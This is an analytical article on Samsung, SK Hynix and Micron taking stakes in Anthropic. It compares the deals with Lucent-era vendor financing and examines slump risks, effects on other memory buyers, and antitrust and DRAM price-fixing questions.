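Micron is the only memory maker that bought twice. It paid 41% more per share in November than in May, and it already had a supply agreement with Anthropic when it bought in November. It may have wanted a larger investment, a closer relationship, or both. The offering price was also attractive in itself, because small investors who bought at the end of the first day paid 17% more. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix is known to have given a reason for not buying again.

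All seven buyers in the placement sell chips, memory or computing capacity that Anthropic uses. The placement provided 22% of the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised in the listing before fees, and critics can fairly call that supplier money. The other 78% came from the public offering, which The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) called the largest stock market debut on record. Most investors in the public offering have nothing to sell to Anthropic. The fact that they were willing to pay $83 a share is the best evidence that the Series H price was reasonable on financial grounds alone, though public investors can be wrong about a whole industry.

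### Vendor financing and Lucent

Much vendor financing is harmless. Car makers lend money to people who buy their cars, and most buyers repay the loans from their wages. Vendor financing becomes a problem when the customer has no other way to pay, because the supplier then records a sale that it has in effect funded with its own money.

Lucent Technologies, once the largest American maker of telephone equipment, is the usual warning. In the late 1990s it lent heavily to new telecom companies that were building networks much faster than they were finding subscribers. In 1998 it agreed to lend one of them, WinStar, up to $2 billion to build its network. Lucent recorded its sales to such customers immediately, but repayment of the loans depended on the customers' future success.

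Investors stopped funding telecom start-ups in 2000, and Lucent lost both sales and loan repayments because many of its customers could no longer place orders or repay what they had borrowed from it. Lucent cut its reported revenue for that year by $679 million after finding sales it should not have counted. WinStar went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent's share price, which had been above $80 in December 1999, fell below $1 in 2002.

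Two investors criticized Nvidia on similar grounds in November 2025. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, wrote that suppliers were funding nearly all the customers in AI. Jim Chanos, who bet against Enron before it collapsed, objected to Nvidia investing in unprofitable companies that then ordered its chips. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that it didn't rely on vendor financing to grow, and that the companies it invested in raised most of their money elsewhere.

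Amodei defended these deals the following month at a New York Times conference. He argued that a young company can't pay for a huge data centre in advance, so it makes sense for a supplier to put up part of the money and the customer to pay the rest from revenue. He also warned that a company can overextend itself by signing too many such deals. All four spoke months before the Series H, and none was discussing memory makers.

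### Deals that tie money to orders

The AI industry's best-known supplier deals have closer links between money and orders than anything the memory makers have disclosed.

In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paid in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. The plan was only a letter of intent, and in early 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round.

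In its October 2025 deal with OpenAI, AMD offered its own shares to its customer instead of investing in it. OpenAI received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. It earns the warrants as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. The warrants work like a discount, except that the discount comes from AMD's shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

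Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to Lucent's loans. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of rent. Anthropic never receives the money in cash, according to Rijo. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

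Broadcom also provided a financial guarantee for a separate $35 billion chip order. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone joined it in a venture to pay for a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic. In *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, Campbell and Pau called this a risky form of vendor financing and noted that Broadcom has less money than Nvidia to absorb a loss.

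| Deal | What the supplier provides | Link to orders |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent and WinStar, 1998 | Loans | WinStar used them to build a network with Lucent's equipment |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2025 plan | Cash for OpenAI shares | Nvidia pays as OpenAI installs its systems |
| AMD and OpenAI, 2025 | Rights to cheap AMD shares | OpenAI earns them as it installs AMD's chips |
| Broadcom and Anthropic, 2026 | Notes in place of rent | Covers only Broadcom's own chips |
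| Memory makers and Anthropic, 2026 | Cash for Anthropic shares | None disclosed |

Anthropic could spend the memory makers' cash on anything, including salaries. It doesn't have to repay the cash, so the investment can't push it into bankruptcy as a loan could. The memory makers record their Anthropic shares as an investment, not a sale, so the purchase doesn't inflate their revenue the way Lucent's loans did.

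Micron's investment in May most resembles vendor financing, because Micron announced it together with a supply agreement. If the agreement's unpublished terms required Anthropic to spend a certain amount with Micron, the investment would look more like a rebate.

### How much of the money could return as orders

Only part of what Anthropic spends on computing reaches a memory maker. The rest pays for processors, networking, buildings, electricity and the profits of cloud companies. A rough estimate of the memory makers' return in orders is:

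**sales returned = investment × memory's share of spending × the three companies' share of memory**

If the three companies invested $15 billion in total, Anthropic spent all of it on computing, and a fifth of that went on memory, their 87% share of the DRAM market would bring them $2.6 billion in sales. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and may be too high or too low because memory prices are changing so fast. The three sold about $168 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, so $2.6 billion is roughly a day and a half of sales. Investing $15 billion to gain that much would be a very poor way to create demand.

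A critic could reply that a company that raises money by selling shares can sign contracts worth much more than it raised. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in the autumn and computing commitments of four to six times that amount. If each dollar from the chipmakers supported four to six dollars of commitments, the $15 billion would bring them between $11 billion and $16 billion in sales, spread over many years. That begins to look worthwhile, but it is only about 2% of one year's DRAM sales for the three companies at the third quarter's pace.

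Anthropic would probably have bought just as much without the chipmakers' money, though the reply assumes otherwise. It raised $91.6 billion from the public in November, more than six times the $15 billion, and could almost certainly have found other buyers for the shares in May. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. By autumn, most of the Series H money was still in the bank and had not yet been spent on orders from any supplier.

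The memory makers also didn't need to create demand in 2026. They were turning customers away, so an extra order from Anthropic mostly took chips that someone else would have bought. Lucent, by contrast, lent its customers money because they couldn't otherwise afford its equipment.

조 (2026), in *[앤스로픽, 상장] 앤스로픽 메모리 '직거래'…삼성·하이닉스 가격 협상력 ↑*, expects Samsung and SK Hynix to gain bargaining power over prices as Anthropic moves towards obtaining hardware directly. But the amount of HBM the accelerators need doesn't depend on who places the order.

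The chipmakers also pay Anthropic to use Claude. Lee reports that Samsung SDS is introducing it to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung companies. Even at an assumed $2,000 per person per year, that would come to $140 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone.

### Anthropic's commitments and its means of paying

Critics have a stronger case when they look at Anthropic's suppliers as a group. Broadcom's notes, the November placement and the $15 billion from cloud companies and Broadcom in the Series H total $83 billion, excluding the memory makers' investment in May. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of further funding to revenue targets, and that part of Amazon's further funding depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes.

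Anthropic's total computing commitments are much larger. Based on the prospectus, Forlini put them at $542 billion to $567 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. The two probably counted different obligations, since Anthropic has cloud contracts, leases that have begun, leases that have not, and agreements with an upper limit but no fixed amount. The $83 billion from suppliers is between 10% and 15% of the total, and an assumed $15 billion from the memory makers is 2% or 3%.

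Anthropic's earlier cash and the money it raised in November total about $249 billion, before fees and recent spending. That covers 31% to 46% of the commitments, so Anthropic would have to pay the remaining $293 billion to $551 billion from revenue or further fundraising. Spread equally over seven years, that would be $42 billion to $79 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. It can't spend all of it on computing, because it also has to pay staff and cover other costs. Anthropic could therefore struggle to honour the larger estimate of its commitments at its current size, but could probably do so at twice the size. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, a rate that would double it in about six months. However, Mowshowitz considered this a slowdown and thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI during the summer.

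Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year is less alarming than it sounds because no cash left the company. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could convert into shares, and as the shares rose in value, accounting rules required it to record a larger debt. Mowshowitz reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the period and cites Bloomberg for an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. WinStar and Lucent's other failed customers had no comparable cash flow or margins.

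Anthropic is a real customer for the memory makers, with its own income and a large reserve, but many of its future orders depend on growth that has not happened yet.

### A fall in AI spending

The memory makers' main financial risk is that Anthropic's shares could lose value at the same time as their own sales fall. In a hypothetical severe slump, businesses cut their AI budgets, memory prices halve, the volume of DRAM sold drops by a tenth, and Anthropic's share price falls by 60%, from $110 to $44. DRAM revenue would then fall by 55%. Micron's revenue fell by a similar proportion, about half, between its 2022 and 2023 financial years.

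| | DRAM sales per year at the Q3 2026 pace | Lost sales in one year | Loss on a $5 billion stake from May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $291 billion | $160 billion | $5.6 billion |
| SK Hynix | $221 billion | $122 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Micron | $159 billion | $87 billion | $5.6 billion |

The last column measures the loss from the December price. Compared with what the chipmakers paid in May, each would be down $1.3 billion.

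Factories cost nearly as much to run when prices are low as when they are high, so most of the lost sales would also be lost profit. The loss on the shares would add between 3% and 7% to the damage. If Micron bought another $5 billion of shares in November, its total loss on shares would be $9.6 billion, or 11% of its lost sales. A slump would put the chipmakers in serious trouble anyway, and the stakes would make it slightly worse.

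The two losses would also make each other worse. At a lower share price, Anthropic would raise less from each new share it sold and would have reason to delay any purchases its contracts allowed it to. Fewer orders would push memory prices down further. Long-term agreements would protect the chipmakers for a while, if customers honoured them. A memory maker that had kept its $5 billion in government bonds would still have the full amount when it most needed cash.

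Investors already treat these risks as connected. Micron's shares fell sharply on 1 October even though its results beat expectations, and The Business Times reported that worries about valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure put pressure on chipmakers' shares again before Anthropic's listing. Anthropic still sold its shares above the price range it first proposed, so the connection is weak over short periods.

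In other circumstances, the shares and the memory business would move in opposite directions. If Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI or Google, its shares would fall, but its rivals would need more memory, which the chipmakers could sell them. If Anthropic's researchers found a way to run Claude with half as much memory, the chipmakers might lose orders while Anthropic's profits and share price rose. The stakes would then offset some of the loss, but only a little, because they are worth a few billion dollars and the chipmakers have hundreds of billions in sales.

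SK Group has more at risk than SK Hynix's results would show. SK Telecom owns Anthropic shares worth billions of dollars, and in July it signed a preliminary agreement with Anthropic to cooperate on a gigawatt-scale data centre in South Korea. SK Telecom plans to open its large data centres in stages from the second half of 2029 and wants to sign up customers before it raises outside money, according to 전. A slump in AI would therefore hurt the group's memory business, the Anthropic stakes held by SK Hynix and SK Telecom, and the data centre project.

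The chipmakers are more likely to be tempted by real vendor financing after their new factories open, from 2027 onward. If demand has weakened by then, they will have chips to sell and customers who are short of money, as Lucent did when it lent to WinStar. A loan to Anthropic then, or a share purchase whose proceeds Anthropic had to spend on memory, would be much more worrying than the 2026 investments.

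## What the stakes mean for other memory buyers and for competition

Until new factories open, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can sell Anthropic more memory only by selling other customers less. The customers who get less will mostly be those who have not already signed long contracts.

Suppose the three companies make 100 units of memory a month and their customers want 140. Without reservations, the companies cut every order by the same proportion. If some customers have reserved memory, the companies fill those orders first and divide the remaining memory proportionally among the other orders.

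| | Wants | No reservations | AI developer reserves | Cloud companies also reserve | Output then rises to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 20 | 14.3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cloud companies | 60 | 42.9 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Phone and PC makers | 50 | 35.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Small firms | 10 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

When the AI developer reserves memory, it gains 5.7 units and the other buyers lose the same amount in total. The cloud companies' reservation hurts other buyers far more because it is three times as large and leaves only 20 units for customers who want 60. Raising output by 20 units would then double what those customers get. Once output reaches 140 units, a reservation no longer reduces anyone else's supply.

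The chipmakers also ration memory by raising prices, so some customers stop buying before their orders are cut. Each gigabyte of HBM displaces more than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM because it uses about three times as much wafer. But some of the memory Anthropic reserves may replace memory that Google or Amazon would have bought to serve Anthropic anyway, and that portion would not add to total demand.

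### New factories

The main new DRAM factories have these planned starting dates, which the companies gave in late 2025 and early 2026:

| Factory | Planned start |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Yongin, South Korea (first of several) | Early 2027 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho | Mid-2027 |
| Micron, Taiwan (bought from PSMC) | Second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea (fifth plant) | 2028 |
| Micron, New York | 2030 |

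A new factory adds little memory in its first months, because the owner installs equipment in stages and customers test the chips before accepting them. Other buyers are therefore unlikely to notice much relief before 2028.

South Korea has much larger plans for later. TechNews' *韓國超級投資案！傳三星、SK 集團豪砸 2,000 兆韓圜，十年新建 4~5 座晶圓廠* (2026) relayed a Korean newspaper's report that the Samsung and SK groups would invest up to 2,000 trillion won (about $1.3 trillion) over ten years and build four or five chip factories. A few days later, *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure* (Lin, 2026) put the chip expansion at 800 trillion won and called it the country's largest ever.

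Customers have already claimed part of the new output. SK Hynix told investors in October that its production through 2029 was "effectively accounted for" (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*), though that included volumes it was still negotiating. Its head of HBM sales said customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply.

A fall in AI spending would help other buyers sooner than any new factory would. Jim Handy, an analyst at the research firm Objective Analysis, told Lee (2026), in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, that memory prices could return to their 2024 levels if the big cloud companies cut back. Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares fell by about a third in the three months to 20 November, so their shareholders may share some of Handy's concern.

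### What OpenAI, Nvidia and the cloud companies have arranged

OpenAI has made a much bigger announcement about memory than Anthropic has. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK Hynix. Capital Brief reported that the two chipmakers were "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", the number of silicon wafers they would begin processing. Analysts put this at about 40% of world supply, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*. If chipmakers' shares of output roughly match their shares of revenue, that would be about 60% of the two companies' combined DRAM output.

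OpenAI did not secure that memory, because the letters obliged nobody to deliver or buy any chips, as The Deep Dive explains. The letters could still have raised prices if other buyers believed the number and hurried to place their own orders. Contract prices surged afterwards, but demand was already rising quickly, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the letters contributed.

Jie describes the 900,000 wafers as a production target, not a binding order. OpenAI was still looking for memory a year later. Altman returned to Seoul at the end of October 2026, met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK Group's chairman. None of the companies announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*.

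The other large buyers have a mixture of contracts and statements of intent.

| Buyer | Arrangement | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supply agreement with Micron; deals with Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Amodei | Signed, but quantities are secret |
| OpenAI | Letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix | None |
| Nvidia | Long-term partnership with SK Hynix | Terms are secret |
| Broadcom | $200 billion memorandum with Samsung, through 2030 | Usually not binding |
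| 14 large customers, including cloud companies | Agreements with SK Hynix, mostly for five years | Contracts with an agreed price range |

Anthropic seems to be ahead of OpenAI in securing memory, since it has signed agreements and OpenAI has disclosed only letters. This doesn't show that the chipmakers favour the company they partly own. SK Hynix gave long-term agreements to 14 customers, and Nvidia and Broadcom buy HBM for accelerators that Anthropic's competitors also use. OpenAI is developing its own accelerator with Broadcom, so it can also get memory through Broadcom's contracts.

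Samsung is also working with OpenAI, and in September the two companies expanded their partnership to cover custom chip production and next-generation memory (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*). Samsung may therefore end up making chips for both Anthropic and its closest competitor.

The best evidence of favouritism would be Anthropic getting memory cheaper or sooner than a competitor with a similar order. No such case is public, and one would be hard to detect because the contracts are secret. Public information suggests that the three memory makers sell to every large AI developer, directly or through the companies that design its accelerators.

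### Phones, PCs and smaller buyers

Phone and PC makers compete for the same DRAM with much less to spend. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* reports that DRAM prices have more than quintupled since 2025, causing most of the recent price rises for PCs and game consoles. Consumers suing the chipmakers allege a larger increase of 697% in 18 months. The figures differ partly because they cover different products and periods.

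김 (2026), in *美 법원 간 글로벌 메모리 과점 체제···삼성전자·SK하이닉스·마이크론 피소*, linked Apple's price increases for MacBooks and iPads to memory. Even Samsung's phone business had to pass on the cost of memory. Shaik (2026), in *Buying a Galaxy S26 series phone just got more expensive*, reported that it raised Galaxy S26 prices in South Korea on 1 October, seven months after launch.

Higher DRAM prices hurt makers of cheap phones most. If the DRAM in a phone used to cost $25 and now costs four times as much, the maker pays $75 more per phone. That is more than a third of the price of a $200 phone but only about 6% of the price of a $1,200 one.

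In February 2026 the research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 12.9% in 2026, to about 1.1 billion, and that the average price would rise 14%. Another firm, Gartner, expected smartphone shipments to fall 8.4% and PC shipments 10.4%, with PC prices up 17%. Both firms made these forecasts early in the year, and memory prices rose much further afterward.

Small firms are in the weakest position because they can't offer a chipmaker a five-year order. They have also lost a supplier, since Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory to consumers and small businesses for about 30 years.

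Chinese memory might help some of these buyers, but in July US lawmakers objected to Apple and other companies seeking it and asked the commerce secretary to ban imports (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*). A ban would leave American buyers even more dependent on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

SEMI, a chip industry group, warned the US government that month not to steer memory prices or production. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling* that SEMI asked the government to let companies keep signing long-term supply deals and to give consumers tax credits for more expensive phones and laptops. Long-term deals give chipmakers the confidence to build factories, but until those factories open, the deals leave less memory for buyers who don't have them. SEMI's proposal would have taxpayers cover part of the cost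 to consumers.

### Anthropic's part in the shortage

Most of these price rises came too early for the stakes to have caused them. By the time the chipmakers invested in May, OpenAI had signed its letters, Micron had announced the end of Crucial, and DRAM contract prices had surged.

Anthropic's demand for memory predates the stakes, though. Its new capacity in 2027 may need 280 to 570 petabytes of HBM. At an assumed 700 gigabytes of finished HBM per wafer, that would take 33,000 to 68,000 wafers a month. If 900,000 wafers a month are 40% of world supply, the world makes about 2.25 million a month, and Anthropic's new accelerators would use 1.5% to 3% of them. The ordinary DRAM in its servers would add to that.

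Even a few per cent can matter, because phone and server makers can't easily do without memory, and a small cut in their supply can raise prices by considerably more than the cut. But if Anthropic didn't exist, many of its customers would pay OpenAI or Google for the same work, and those companies would need memory too. AI demand as a whole has clearly hurt other buyers, but Anthropic's share of that harm is small. No public evidence links any of the harm to the chipmakers' stakes in Anthropic.

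### Three rivals with shares in one customer

The stakes also raise competition questions that would remain even if memory were plentiful. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are supposed to compete for Anthropic's orders, and each now profits when Anthropic does well. They might favour Anthropic over other AI developers, or learn about each other through it.

Favouring Anthropic would lose a chipmaker money, because its stake is too small to recover more than very little of the profit it would give up by offering Anthropic a discount or refusing to supply OpenAI. If one chipmaker refused, OpenAI could buy from the other two, so a refusal would work only if all three joined in, and an agreement to do that would very likely be illegal.

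Information is a more realistic concern, because even a tiny shareholder can learn something valuable. Anthropic knows what each of the three charges and how much each can deliver. If one of them learned the others' terms through Anthropic, it would have less reason to offer a low price. Anthropic has a strong reason to prevent this, since a buyer gets better offers when its suppliers can't see each other's bids. It has less reason to hide its own plans, and the three competitors could more easily avoid building too much capacity if they all knew how much memory a big customer would need. But they could learn this without owning shares, because customers routinely give suppliers forecasts.

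Samsung could also learn about the chip plans of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Foundries routinely face this problem and promise to keep each customer's designs secret. TSMC makes chips for rival companies, and its business depends on keeping that promise.

### The legal tests

In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying another company's shares where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". It covers small stakes as well as takeovers, but it exempts shares that a company buys solely as an investment and doesn't use to reduce competition. BNN Bloomberg reported that Micron made a "strategic investment", and Micron paired it with a supply agreement, so the company might have trouble relying on that exemption. A regulator would still have to show probable harm to competition.

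Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It would apply if the chipmakers agreed with each other, or through Anthropic, on prices, output or which customers to supply. Owning shares in the same company isn't such an agreement.

Companies must also notify US authorities before they buy voting shares worth more than a set amount, about $134 million in 2026. Non-voting shares are generally exempt, as are holdings of up to 10% bought purely as an investment.

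South Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act forbids share purchases that substantially restrict competition. Buyers normally have to report a purchase only when they reach 20% of a company's voting shares, or 15% if the company is listed. None of the chipmakers could own nearly that much. The rules on dominant companies are more relevant. Korean law presumes that up to three companies are dominant if they together have at least 75% of a market, but it excludes any company with less than 10%. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have 87% of worldwide DRAM revenue, so they would probably qualify. A dominant company may not unfairly obstruct other businesses, for instance by refusing to supply them without good reason.

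The closest official study is a January 2025 report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition authority. It covers cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers, namely Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled staff, make it harder for the AI developer to change providers, and give the cloud company access to the developer's sensitive technical and business information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

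The first and third of those concerns also apply to memory. The second is weaker, because Anthropic deals with all three large memory makers and mostly leaves the choice of memory to others. The cloud companies also had much more power over Anthropic. FTC staff described consultation rights, some exclusivity, and requirements to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The memory makers have disclosed no similar terms.

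The chipmakers' holdings are small and probably mostly nonvoting, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all compete with Anthropic for memory. These facts are a good answer to the fear that the chipmakers will control Anthropic or abandon its competitors. They don't fully answer the concern about information, which depends on what the companies tell each other rather than on voting power.

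### The price-fixing cases

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would face more suspicion than most companies because of their history. From about 1998 to 2002, the leading DRAM makers secretly coordinated the prices they charged large computer companies such as Dell and Apple. In the US, Samsung pleaded guilty and paid $300 million, and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty and paid $185 million. Infineon of Germany and Elpida of Japan also pleaded guilty. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating with the investigation, although TechSpot lists it among the companies that pleaded guilty.

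Buyers later sued the same three companies over their limits on supply between 2016 and 2018. A court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. Competitors in a small industry often make similar decisions without agreeing to, which is legal, so plaintiffs need additional facts that point to an agreement.

Seventeen consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron on 25 June 2026, three days after Micron announced its agreement with Anthropic, alleging that the three companies conspired to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. In *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, James (2026) saw HBM as the new element that might help them succeed where earlier plaintiffs had failed.

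On 14 November, federal judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). She was more troubled by a combination of decisions than by the move into HBM, which she didn't find suspicious by itself because HBM was more profitable at the time. All three companies signed long-term contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such contracts to major buyers of ordinary DRAM. All three also decided within one quarter to stop making mainstream DDR4, and none greatly expanded ordinary DRAM production despite record prices.

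The judge gave particular weight to the allegation that in January 2026 all three companies began asking customers nearly identical questions about how they would use the memory. The companies said that booming AI demand explained their behaviour, but she noted that the boom had started years before the questions. At this stage she had to assume that the allegations were true, and the plaintiffs have not proved any of them.

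The case concerns conduct from before the chipmakers bought their Anthropic shares, and it isn't about Anthropic. But it makes long-term AI contracts more sensitive, because the plaintiffs use such contracts as evidence. If the plaintiffs win, the chipmakers may have to be more careful about any arrangement that gives AI companies priority over other customers, including a supply agreement with a company they partly own.

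No competition authority appears to have taken public action over the three chipmakers' stakes in Anthropic. The US keeps merger notifications confidential and authorities often don't announce early inquiries, so officials may have looked at the stakes privately. Britain's competition authority examined Google's much larger investment in Anthropic and decided in November 2024 that the investment didn't give Google enough influence to justify a merger investigation.
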